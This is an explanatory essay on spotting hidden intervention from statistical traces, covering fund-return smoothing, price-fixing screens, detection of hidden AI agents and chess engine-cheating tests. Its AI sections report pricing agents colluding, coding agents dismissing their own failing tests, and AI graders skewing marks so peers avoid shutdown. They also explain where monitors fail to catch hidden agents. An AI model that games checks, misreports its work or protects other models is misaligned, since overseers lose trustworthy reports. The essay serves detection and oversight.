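The SEC had data. Notes from May 2006 in its files mention a client's monthly returns going back to December 1990 (SEC, 2006), apparently the same series that Bernard and Boyle later analysed. According to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, Markopolos told Congress that probably nobody at the agency could do the mathematics. He also pointed out that the SEC could simply have asked the exchange whether Madoff's trades existed.

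That check would have been far more decisive than a Sharpe ratio. Madoff Trustee's *Split-Strike Conversion IA Business Options Volume Analysis* (2026), a court exhibit, compares the trades in Madoff's records with actual market volumes. For 6 January 2000, his records listed 78,706 contracts in one call option, while the whole market traded 421. The 2006 notes record the explanation that the trades took place in Europe. That might have weakened the comparison, but the SEC could then have asked who was on the other side of the trades.

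Like Madoff's, the smooth returns of the Japanese firm AIJ drew a warning that investors could have acted on. AIJ claimed to have earned 241% since 2002, and an industry newsletter called its results "unnaturally stable" in 2009. Reports of the scandal were emerging three years later, when Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012) appeared.

### How averaging hides risk

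A manager can make returns smoother without inventing any. Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov described how in 2004, using a model in which each reported return is a weighted average of current and past true returns:

reported return = θ₀ × this month's true return + θ₁ × last month's + θ₂ × the month before's

The weights θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ add up to 1, so the fund eventually reports every gain and loss in full. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the investments lose 10% this month, the fund reports a loss of 5% now, 3% next month and 2% the month after.

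Suppose the true returns are independent from month to month and always have the same standard deviation. The average return stays the same, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The square root of 0.38 is about 0.62, so the reported standard deviation is 62% of the true one. The Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation, so it is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.62. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would report about 0.81 and look much safer than it is.

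Averaging also leaves a trace. Each month's true return affects three reported returns, so neighbouring reports resemble each other. The correlation between successive reported returns is

(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.38 = 0.55

Without smoothing, the correlation between consecutive monthly reports would be zero. Reports two months apart have a correlation of 0.26, and reports three months apart have none. An analyst can estimate the smoothing weights from these correlations and use them to calculate the true standard deviation of returns.

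The effect also fades over longer periods. With these weights, the fund's twelve-month returns would have about 97% of their true standard deviation, because nearly all of each year's gains and losses appear within the same year. A fund may therefore be averaging its returns if they vary little from month to month but are volatile from year to year.

This method would probably have missed Madoff. To reduce the simulated strategy's standard deviation from 10.72% to 2.45% by averaging, a manager would have to spread each month's return evenly over about 19 months, which would give successive returns a correlation of about 0.95. But the monthly returns that Markopolos gave the SEC went from 3.01% in August 1993 to 0.02% in September and 2.09% in October. Someone who makes up each month's return separately can keep the standard deviation low without making successive returns correlated.

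### Assets that are rarely traded

Smooth returns usually have a cause other than fraud. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov thought the most likely explanation was that many funds hold rarely traded assets. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the pattern. O'Reilly's *Detecting Abnormal Return Patterns* notes that some have treated correlation between successive returns as a sign of fraud and others as a sign of rarely traded assets.

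A fund that owns office buildings may go years without selling one, so each quarter an appraiser estimates each building's price, partly from recent sales of similar buildings. If the market falls sharply, few of those sales will reflect the new prices, and the appraiser will lower the valuations only gradually. The fund's reported returns will then follow the smoothing model even if everyone involved is honest.

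Private property funds also show that the original model is too simple. Their reported returns depend on the past returns of similar funds as well as their own. One plausible reason is that different appraisers rely on the same old sales. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, show the same pattern. A correction that uses only a fund's own history will therefore leave some of the smoothing in place, so the fund will still look safer than it is.

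Comparing good months with bad ones is one way to separate deliberate smoothing from slow appraisal. Slow appraisals should delay gains as well as losses, whereas a manager trying to impress investors would rather report gains at once and spread out the losses. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) lists this asymmetry as a separate warning sign. It seems to be better evidence of intent than smoothness alone, although an honest fund might also be slower to recognise losses if owners refuse to sell when prices are low.

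How suspicious smooth returns are depends mostly on what the fund owns. They are weak evidence of fraud in a fund full of office buildings, because appraisals are slow to reflect changes in value. Madoff claimed to own shares in large companies and options on a major index, which have market prices every day, so slow appraisal could not explain his results.

### The missing small losses

A manager who only wants to avoid reporting a loss can adjust the small losses instead of smoothing the whole series. If the fund has lost 0.1%, a slightly generous valuation turns the loss into a small reported gain. Over many months and funds, this would leave too few results just below zero and too many just above it. An AI agent's selective repairs would leave the same pattern around a pass mark.

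Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, pooled the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses. Two further results suggested manipulation. The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit, when an inflated valuation would be riskier. It also disappeared when they combined returns into two-month periods, as it would if managers slightly overstated one month's return and corrected it the next, because the exaggeration and its correction would cancel out.

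But hedge fund fees can create the same gap. Suppose a manager takes 20% of any gain and nothing from a loss. Gains between 0 and 1% before fees become gains between 0 and 0.8% after fees, while losses don't change. The same number of gains now falls within a narrower range, so returns just above zero become 25% more densely packed.

In *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, Jorion and Schwarz found no gap for funds without such fees until they subtracted hypothetical ones. When they used returns before fees, the gap vanished for funds that mainly traded shares but only shrank for funds with less easily traded assets. They attribute the remaining gap mostly to the assets themselves, partly because bond yields rarely go below zero.

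*Discontinuities in Returns* (Chan, 2021) found another innocent cause. Australian pension funds must report income, such as dividends, separately from changes in the value of their assets. Across 12,412 quarterly reports, total returns had a gap at zero, but changes in value alone formed a smooth bell curve. If managers had been inflating valuations, the changes in value should have had a gap too. The gap in total returns arose because shares that had fallen in value tended to pay more income relative to their price, which turned many small losses into gains.

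The same gap appeared in the returns of listed American shares, which come from public market prices that no fund manager can adjust. Chan therefore considers the gap unreliable evidence of manipulation, and adds that its absence does not show honesty.

Chan found that the gap weakens over longer periods even without manipulation, which may explain Bollen and Pool's two-month result. Fees and dividends are less able to explain why the gap disappears just before an audit. *The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions* (Cici, Kempf and Puetz, 2013) provides more direct evidence that some managers adjust valuations. It compared the values that hedge funds reported for their shares with closing market prices. The two differed for about 7% of positions, and advisers with more of these differences had a larger gap at zero. Misreporting probably contributes to the gap, but a gap by itself cannot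 show that a particular fund is cheating.

The bias ratio turns the same idea into one number for each fund. Adil Abdulali, then at the investment firm Protégé Partners, proposed it in 2006:

bias ratio = (months with a return from 0 to +1 standard deviation) / (1 + months with a loss of up to 1 standard deviation)

Adding 1 to the number of small losses prevents division by zero. A fund with 40 small gains and 9 small losses has a ratio of 40 ÷ (9 + 1), or 4. If the returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio is close to 1.

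A good fund's returns average above zero, however, and a higher average raises the ratio even when no losses are missing. Returns that followed a bell curve with Fairfield Sentry's average and standard deviation would give a ratio of about 2.9 over 215 months. Rarely traded assets can also raise the ratio by lowering the standard deviation. The ratio is therefore only useful for comparing funds that hold similar assets and have similar average returns.

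### Red flags in thousands of funds

An odd result on any one of these measures can have an innocent explanation, but a fund that looks odd on several may deserve attention. Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, tested a set of such red flags on 8,770 hedge funds with returns between 1994 and 2008. Of these, 195 had faced SEC enforcement or investor lawsuits.

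Some flags tested for smoothing or a gap at zero. Others tested for signs that someone had typed in the numbers, such as too many returns of exactly zero, too many repeated values or an odd pattern in the last digit. A fund triggered the flag for too few losses if the probability of having so few was below 10%. That threshold is loose, because ten independent flags set at this level would give an honest fund about a 65% chance of triggering at least one.

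The researchers separated funds accused of misreporting from those accused of other violations, such as insider trading, which need not affect the accuracy of returns. One flag marked funds whose returns had no reliable relationship with any common investment style. *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2019) reports that this flag was triggered by 51% of the funds accused of misreporting and 23% of the funds with clean records. A triggered flag therefore only slightly more than doubles the odds that a fund is misreporting. A manager with an original strategy could trigger it too.

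Combining the flags into one score worked better. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bilney, 2013), a summary of the study for investment professionals, reports that almost 50% of the funds accused of misreporting scored higher than 90% of the clean funds. Since only 10% of clean funds scored that high, a score above this cut-off multiplies the odds of misreporting by about five. If 2% of funds misreport, a fund with a high score still has only about a 9% chance of being a misreporter.

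These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Some of the "clean" funds may be undetected frauds, as Bollen suggested, which would make the flags look worse than they are. But investors and regulators may have noticed some of the accused funds because their returns looked strange, in which case the flags would do worse on frauds that nobody suspects yet.

Bollen compares using the flags to how authorities choose which tax returns to audit. That seems the right way to use them, provided the authorities can inspect the flagged cases. Chan notes that Bollen and Pool's earlier work on the gap at zero implied more than 20,000 cases of manipulation in one database. In 2006, the SEC was able to examine 321 hedge fund managers.

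### Prices that barely move

Economists also look for smoothness in prices. Competing firms usually change their prices as costs and demand change, but firms that have secretly agreed on a price have reasons to keep it steady, because each change requires a new agreement and might look like cheating to a partner. A variance screen therefore flags markets where prices vary unusually little, especially if they are also high.

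Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Luke Froeb, John Geweke and Christopher Taylor developed the best-known version in 2006. They studied the prices the American military paid for frozen perch before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation more than tripled. Such analyses often divide the standard deviation by the average, so that expensive and cheap products are comparable. On that measure, prices became at least 3.5 times as variable.

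The researchers then searched for groups of petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, with unusually steady prices between 1996 and 2002, and found none. Nobody knows whether any stations were conspiring, so the result doesn't show how often the screen misses a conspiracy. The screen can also raise false alarms, since prices may be steady because costs are steady or because a long-term contract fixes them.

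It is unclear whether the screen would work on AI agents that set prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them, without communicating and without instructions to cooperate. But costs and demand in the basic simulation never changed, so the competitive price would have been constant too, and a variance screen could not have distinguished it from the higher prices. The researchers could detect the high prices because they could calculate the competitive price, which a regulator usually can't do so easily.

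Agents built on language models can behave similarly. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked such agents to set prices in simulated markets. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged.

Evidence from real markets suggests that looking for steady prices could be a mistake. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

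This is close to detecting a hidden AI agent, but the sign was more activity rather than less. Software can change a price at almost no cost and detect a rival's price change immediately, so it has less need than a human cartel to keep prices stable. The researchers had no list of actual users to check their classification against, so its error rate is unknown. The variance screen's error rate on AI pricing agents also appears to be unknown, and a screen tuned to human conspiracies might miss software that keeps prices high while changing them several times a day.

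## What trace would a hidden AI agent leave?

Different interventions can leave opposite traces. For example, human cartels keep prices steady, while pricing software changes them often. The table below pairs the main kinds of hidden intervention with the traces they should leave. The pairings come from arithmetic, and researchers have tested few of them on real AI agents.

| What the agent does | Trace in the results | Ordinary causes of the same trace |
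| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a little every time | Higher average, same spread | A better tool, practice, easier work |
| Repairs the bad results | No lower tail, a slightly higher average, a smaller spread | A quality check that rejects bad items |
| Corrects every deviation | A changed spread and a changed correlation between successive results | A thermostat or other automatic control |
| Invents the records | Values that are too regular or too close to the theory | Rounding, or leaving out failed attempts |
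| Helps many units at once | Results or errors that are alike across units | Shared training, shared suppliers, hard questions |
| Does harm that nobody measures | None | Not applicable |

### A missing tail

Suppose a laboratory scores every batch of a product. Without tampering, the scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that runs the equipment overnight secretly scraps any batch that scores below −1 and makes replacements until one scores above −1.

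About 15.9% of honest scores fall below −1. The agent removes them all, which leaves a bell curve with its left end cut off. The new average is the height of the original curve at −1 divided by the share of the curve above −1:

0.2420 / 0.8413 ≈ 0.2876

For a cut at −1, the new variance is 1 minus this average minus its square:

1 − 0.2876 − 0.2876² ≈ 0.63

The standard deviation is the square root of that variance, about 0.79. So the average has risen by 0.29 and the spread has shrunk by a fifth. Neither change would be obvious in a few dozen scores.

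The missing scores are much easier to notice. Suppose the laboratory accepts one false positive in 1,000. The chance that an honest process produces n scores with none below −1 is 0.8413ⁿ, which drops to 0.001 at n = 40. The laboratory can raise an alarm if none of the 40 scores is below −1. This rule always catches the agent, because the agent never lets such a score through.

A test on the average needs far more data. The average of n honest scores exceeds 3.090/√n once in 1,000 times, so the alarm has to go there. With the agent at work, the average has a standard error of 0.7935/√n. For 90% power, 0.2876 must lie 1.282 of these standard errors above the alarm level, which gives

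n = ((3.090 + 1.282 × 0.7935) / 0.2876)² ≈ 204

After 40 scores, this test would catch the agent less than 6% of the time. A test for an unusually small spread is barely better and needs roughly 190 scores.

The difference grows if the agent does less. Suppose it leaves the bad batches alone and changes only their recorded scores, to exactly −1. The average then rises by only 0.08, and a test based on the average would need about 2,500 scores. The 40-score rule works as before, and the laboratory might need fewer than 40 scores, since about one in six would be exactly −1.

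The rule is fragile, though. If the agent overlooks one bad score in ten, the rule detects it only 53% of the time after 40 scores. Waiting for 67 scores and allowing up to two bad ones raises the detection rate to 91%. A wrong null model is a bigger problem. If honest batches actually score below −1 only 10% of the time, 40 good scores in a row will occur by luck about once in 68 tries instead of once in 1,000. The laboratory also has to choose the cutoff before looking at the data.

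### Steady help and constant correction

An agent that adds the same 0.2876 to every score leaves no gap and keeps the spread at 1. Only the average changes, and a test with the same error rates would need about 231 scores to detect the change. The laboratory would also need a trustworthy record of the average from before the agent arrived.

That record can be hard to get, even in a simulation. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated small groups of AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. They summarised each group's answers at every step on a control chart, which raises an alarm when the latest value falls outside limits calculated from earlier ones. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. When the limits came from one early period, this ordinary learning set off repeated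 alarms. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps stopped most of these alarms, but it also means that a lasting change becomes part of the data used to set the limits. In the mathematical model behind the chart, the alarm rate returns to normal once the change has filled the 200-step window.

An agent that starts helping in the laboratory on a particular night may leave a visible jump in the results. If it was already helping when the laboratory measured its baseline, there is no jump, because the null model already includes its help.

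The trace of constant correction depends on how the process behaves by itself. Suppose 90% of an oven's deviation from the right temperature carries over from each hour to the next, and a new random disturbance is added each hour. If an agent removes half of each deviation before it carries over, the correlation between successive readings falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the standard deviation of the readings falls from 2.29 to 1.12 times that of the disturbances. Smoothing fund returns by averaging also reduces their spread, but it raises the correlation between successive results instead of lowering it.

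Now suppose the oven doesn't drift and each reading is independent of the last. If an agent responds to every deviation by moving the setting equally far in the opposite direction, each reading combines a new disturbance with the reverse of the previous one. This raises the standard deviation by 41% and gives successive readings a correlation of −0.5. A test for correlation would quickly detect this agent, which a test for smoothness would miss.

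### One agent, many units

An agent that helps many teams may leave each team's record looking normal but make the average across teams vary more than it should. Suppose the agent works for 100 teams and has good and bad days that affect them all, so that any two teams' results have a correlation of 0.2. If each team's results have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent teams would have a standard deviation of 0.1. With the shared agent, it would be 0.46, more than four times as large.

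Cheating by teachers in Chicago's schools offers a human analogy. When one teacher corrects many pupils' answer sheets, the corrected sheets tend to resemble each other. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) looks for blocks of identical answers, unusual correlation between classmates, and pupils who miss easy questions but get hard ones right. Some of the classes it flagged had gained only slightly more in reading than the city average of 14.3 points. When the school authority retested them under controlled conditions, they lost 8.8 points, which left a real gain of 7.8, about half a normal year's progress. A test for high scores would have missed these classes, because the cheating had only raised poor results to ordinary ones.

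Different AI models often make the same mistakes, even when no single agent connects them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So if two teams make the same strange mistake, they may both have used AI without having used the same one.

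How much agreement is too much depends on the null model. Suppose two teams have no contact and each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all questions are equally hard, both will be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so they should match on 58%. But if half the questions are easy, with each team getting 95% of them right, and half are hard, with each getting 45% right, each team still scores 70% but they should match on 70.5%.

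Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this correction in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* to earlier measurements of agreement between AI models, including those of Kim and colleagues. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement.

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real connection. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, their statistical model attributed the shared mistakes to hard questions, and the correlation fell to the level of noise. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. Similarly, an agent that had helped every team in a comparison could go undetected, because the analysis would attribute its mistakes to hard questions.

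The most direct search for such a shared mark used human forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) showed that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors on 568 questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. Forecasters who relied on any of the three should therefore have drifted in a similar direction. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts did move toward the models' predictions. But they also moved toward the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro could not distinguish the models' remaining influence from zero. A small influence is still possible, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

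Spiro also found that human forecasters' errors already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT was released, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are very few, but the models plausibly learned human biases from their training data, which would explain the resemblance. People may therefore make errors like an AI model's without having used one.

### From an anomaly to an agent

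Suppose the laboratory's scores do lack a lower tail. An inspector who openly scraps bad batches would leave the same trace as the hidden agent, and so would a new machine that never makes a bad batch or an AI assistant that everyone knows about. These explanations predict the scores equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and collecting more scores will never change their relative odds. The laboratory can use the scores to show that the null model is wrong, but it needs other evidence to show that an agent acted.

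A record can look suspiciously clean even when no one has intervened. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system built on AI agents in which 67 automated checks had run empty commands for months, so they tested nothing and raised no alarms. Someone who saw only that clean record might have suspected that a hidden agent was fixing faults.

If an agent did act, the anomaly may not show which one. Helm and colleagues' control chart describes the group as a whole, so an alarm doesn't identify the agent that caused it. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of AI agents, has a separate step that tries to identify the cause of each anomaly, but it often mislabels deliberate attacks as hallucinations, which are false statements a model produces without anyone having tampered with it. Jacob and Levitt faced a similar difficulty in Chicago. They use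 "teacher cheating" as shorthand for cheating by any member of staff, and in at least two schools the evidence pointed to administrators.

Evidence of identity usually has to come from outside the results. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a program that looks for undisclosed agents on company computers by combining weak signs from running programs, network connections, files and system settings. It ignores performance. Experts disagree about how long technical traces will remain useful. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a software engineer argues that agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people, so trying to tell them apart will bring diminishing returns. A machine learning engineer suggests looking for habits instead, such as a preference for certain domain names or misplaced emojis in system health checks.

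Motive can also help distinguish cheating from luck. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) found that the apparent frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which luck would not explain. Motive is harder to use this way with an AI agent, because its reasons for intervening may be unknown.

The results also can't show whether a gain is real or exists only in the record. AI agents can falsify a record. In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, AI graders skewed their marks in favour of other agents that would be shut down if they scored low. Chicago's retest was designed to separate real gains from those that existed only in the record. In 2002, three to four weeks after the original exam, the school authority gave 117 classes a different version of it. Its own staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets.

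When retested, classes with both large gains and suspicious answers lost 16.2 points in reading, slightly more than a typical year's progress. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers improved a little. Randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points in reading and maths combined, so pupils' lack of effort on a test that didn't count can explain only a small part of the larger drop. Four classes retested only because of anonymous tips lost 6.8 points in reading, so the statistical screen seems to have missed some cheating.

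Software teams can do something similar by running tests that the agent has never seen. *FeatureArc* (2026) asked coding agents to add features to a program in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. The agents stopped work when their own tests passed, but passing those tests was a poor predictor of passing the hidden ones. Even among stages that targeted all the criteria, 45% failed the hidden tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one of the agent's own tests still failing, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already there. It had checked by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

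A gain that survives a retest may still be the agent's work. If an agent secretly repaired the team's program, the program will pass the retest, because the repair is real. To find out how good the team's own work is, someone has to repeat it without the agent.

### Harm that nobody measures

A test for results that are too good cannot distinguish an honest system from an agent that leaves the measured results unchanged. Such an agent could copy private data, waste money or weaken a program's security without changing how often the nightly check passes. The test would raise an alarm equally often for both, so its power would equal its false positive rate.

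This happens in code that agents write, though apparently by mistake. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, collected 1,030 runs of agents using GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on security-related programming tasks. In 170 runs (17%), the code passed its functional checks but kept an existing security flaw or gained a new one. One program built operating-system commands from text its users supplied, which can let an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous step in place. The program passed its tests because they used only harmless text, and a deliberate backdoor could leave the same record of passed tests.

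Invented data can also escape detection, because an agent can write a program that draws random numbers with the expected average and spread. If the null model specifies only the average and spread, the invented data will fit it as well as real data do, but no better.

A false report may not affect any measured quantity either. In Wu's system, a logging fault put an error page among the material for a daily digest. The language model turned it into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and sent it to the user. There had been no crisis, and every automated test passed. Wu documents 22 failures that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The study includes only failures that automated monitoring had missed for a time, so it can't show how often such monitoring works. People found about 70% of the failures by noticing something wrong in the system's output.

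## What has chess learned from looking for hidden computer help?

Chess organisers have spent longer than anyone else trying to detect hidden machine help from performance alone. A chess engine, a program that calculates the best moves, is far stronger than any human, so a player who secretly consults one gains a huge advantage. Cheating with an engine is a closer analogy for hidden AI agents than invented data or smooth fund returns, because the help comes from a machine. The analogy is limited because an agent can intervene on its own, without a person consulting it as a player consults an engine.

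Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong chess player, developed the main method for detecting hidden computer help. According to TIME, he began working on the problem in 2006, when the Russian champion Vladimir Kramnik visited the bathroom so often during a game that people suspected him of cheating. Regan found that Kramnik's moves resembled an engine's, but not closely enough to justify the accusation. Kramnik later made cheating accusations himself, and in July 2026 the International Chess Federation (FIDE) suspended him for at least a year, ABC News reported in *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026).

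### From engine values to a z-score

Regan's method starts by using a strong chess engine to value the possible moves in each position. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, wanted an engine so much stronger than the best humans that it could serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. The engine measures value in pawns, so a move worth 0.3 less than the best one leaves the player about a third of a pawn worse off.

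A statistical model then uses these values to predict how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move. The values are its only information about chess, as Regan (2024) explains in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*. The model describes the player with three numbers, which normally come from the player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Sensitivity (s) reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, consistency (c) how well the player avoids blunders, and the third number how deeply the player thinks. Regan fitted these numbers to slow, in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating.

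An early published version of the model used only s and c. If the best move has probability p₁, a worse move has probability

pᵢ = p₁ᵏ, where k = e^((δᵢ/s)^c)

Here δᵢ is the value the move loses, scaled so that a lost pawn matters less when one side is already far ahead. Going from one pawn ahead to level counts as 0.69, but going from six pawns ahead to five counts as only 0.15. Suppose a position has just two sensible moves and the worse one has δ equal to s. Then k is about 2.72, and because the two probabilities must add up to 1, the better move has 67% and the worse one 33%. For a more perceptive player with half the s, and c equal to 1, the better move's probability rises to 80%.

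The last step compares the player's choices with these predictions. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the score as

z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

For each position, mᵢ is 1 if the player chose the engine's top-ranked move and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the predicted probability of that choice. The top line is the number of matches minus the predicted number, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that difference.

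Suppose a player faces 200 positions, the model predicts 55% agreement with the engine, and the player matches it 135 times. The expected number of matches is 110, so the surplus is 25. If every position has the same 55% chance of a match, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7.04, which gives a z-score of 3.55. An honest player would do this well about once in 5,200 tries.

That figure treats every position as a separate event, but a player who has found the right plan may play several good moves in a row. This dependence makes the total vary more, so Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers z by 10–15%. He chose that amount and checked it with millions of resampling trials. In the example, z drops to between 3.02 and 3.20, and the odds become less extreme, between 1 in 790 and 1 in 1,450. This is equivalent to treating the 200 positions as 145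 to 162 independent ones.

The mix of positions matters even more. Suppose the player should find the best move 90% of the time in half of them, where it is obvious, and 20% of the time in the other half, where it is very hard to find. The expected total is still 110, but the standard deviation falls to 5, so the same 135 matches give a z-score of 5.0 before the correction. At most ten of the surplus matches can come from the easy positions, so at least 15 must come from the hard ones.

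Regan runs two other tests. One counts moves as good as the engine's top move, and the other measures how much value the player's moves lost on average. The model combines all three results into a single z-score.

### Screening and the full test

The full analysis takes hours per game, so Regan begins with a quicker screen. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) compares the screen's score, the Raw Outlier Index, to the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 is three standard deviations above average and happens naturally about once in 750 cases, while a score of 70 happens about once in 30,000.

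The screen compares a player with broad averages for the same rating. Players rated 2100 are expected to match the engine about 50% of the time, and that figure rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800. By default the screen covers turns 9 to 60 of each game, and results can be ready within an hour of the games finishing. An engine's top choice can change as it calculates, and a common mistake in complaints from other players is to count a move as a match if it was the top choice at any moment. Regan avoids this by stopping the engine at a fixed point. He also counts every move in the range, not just a streak selected afterwards.

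Regan treats a score below 60 as completely normal and might dismiss a complaint on that basis unless there was more specific evidence. Above 60 he may look further, and above 70 he can call for the full test if the player is among the tournament leaders. High scores can occur by chance, since FIDE's prize-giving events produce almost 100,000 player results a year. In 2023 his screen gave a score of 75, five standard deviations above average, to a player rated in the 1400s. The player had won only 4 points from 9 games, so any engine help had apparently made little difference.

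The full test analyses the actual positions. Most often they turn out to have been more forcing or clear-cut than usual, so an honest player would have matched the engine more often. In the worked example, raising the expected agreement from 55% to 60% cuts the uncorrected z-score from 3.55 to 2.17. Regan uses the coin-toss scale for the screen partly to remind arbiters not to judge anyone by it.

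### How high is high enough?

Sources disagree about the threshold for an accusation. Turk and Polson put it at around 4, and the slides *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* say that statistics can stand alone only above 5, "maybe 4.75 or 4.5". FIDE's *Annex 7.8.2* has a single threshold of 4.25. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which apply from 18 November 2024, settle the matter by setting different thresholds for different situations:

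| Situation | z-score | How often chance alone produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-person chess, no other evidence | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Online chess, no other evidence | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Other evidence of cheating | 2.50 | 1 in 161 |

FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already contained the in-person threshold of 5.00 and the supporting threshold of 2.50. FIDE (2025) updated its fair-play definitions and its rules on finances and titles, but the decision did not mention the regulations that contain these thresholds.

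Regan's method is the only one that FIDE's 2024 rules approve for measuring whether someone is playing too well for their rating. A score above the relevant threshold creates a presumption of cheating, and the player then has to prove innocence. But FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well.

The online threshold is lower because online cheating is more common. Regan estimates that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online players cheat, compared with between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 in person. If every cheater scored above the threshold, a z-score of 5.00 in person would mean the odds in favour of cheating were between about 350 to 1 and 700 to 1. FIDE aims for 99% to 99.9% confidence, which it considers enough for the "comfortable satisfaction" that sports tribunals require.

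But many cheaters score below the threshold. Regan argues that this doesn't affect the odds that a flagged player cheated, because a less sensitive test would also flag fewer brilliant honest players. That seems wrong if honest players' scores follow the bell curve, as he says they do in his model. The curve fixes the share of honest players who score above the threshold, so a test that catches fewer cheaters still raises the same number of false alarms. If the test catches only a tenth of cheaters, the odds for in-person play fall to between 35 and 70 to 1, just short of FIDE's range.

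Other evidence can make a much lower z-score persuasive. Regan describes a player with a z-score of 3.29 who had worn a heavy sweater in hot June weather. An honest player reaches that score about once in 2,000 tries, and Regan guessed that at most ten players a year dress like that. An innocent player would therefore combine such a score with such clothing only about once in 200 years. But if investigators could choose from a list of ten such oddities, they would make a mistake about once in 20 years. Regan would not count oddities unrelated to cheating, such as green sneakers. A sharper model and more games later raised the sweater wearer's z-score above 6.

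### What happened in real cases

Regan's results have sometimes agreed with other evidence. TIME reports that his software supported the accusations against the French grandmaster Sebastian Feller and the Bulgarian player Borislav Ivanov. Both denied cheating, but Feller's accomplice confessed. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed when confronted with Regan's data. Regan also discovered in 2013 that someone had made up some games in a Russian tournament to raise certain players' ratings, which is closer to falsifying a log than to getting secret help.

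Confessions suggest that Regan's test can identify real cheaters, but they are little help in estimating how many it misses. Fabiano Caruana, a leading grandmaster, said he knew of a cheater whom the test had not caught. Regan accepted that it is "not so sensitive". He usually needs at least four games to see a pattern, and his rule of thumb is that he could catch someone who cheats three times a game over nine games. A player who takes less help than that can still benefit, which is the subject of *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026).

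The narrow range of match rates makes detection harder. If a player rated 2100 used just enough help to play like someone rated 2800, matches over 200 positions would rise from about 100 to 122, a z-score of only 3.1. To reach 5.00 on average after Regan's reduction, the test would need 640 to 715 positions, or about 26 to 29 games. His other two tests might reduce that number, and it would be lower for a player who copied the engine more often.

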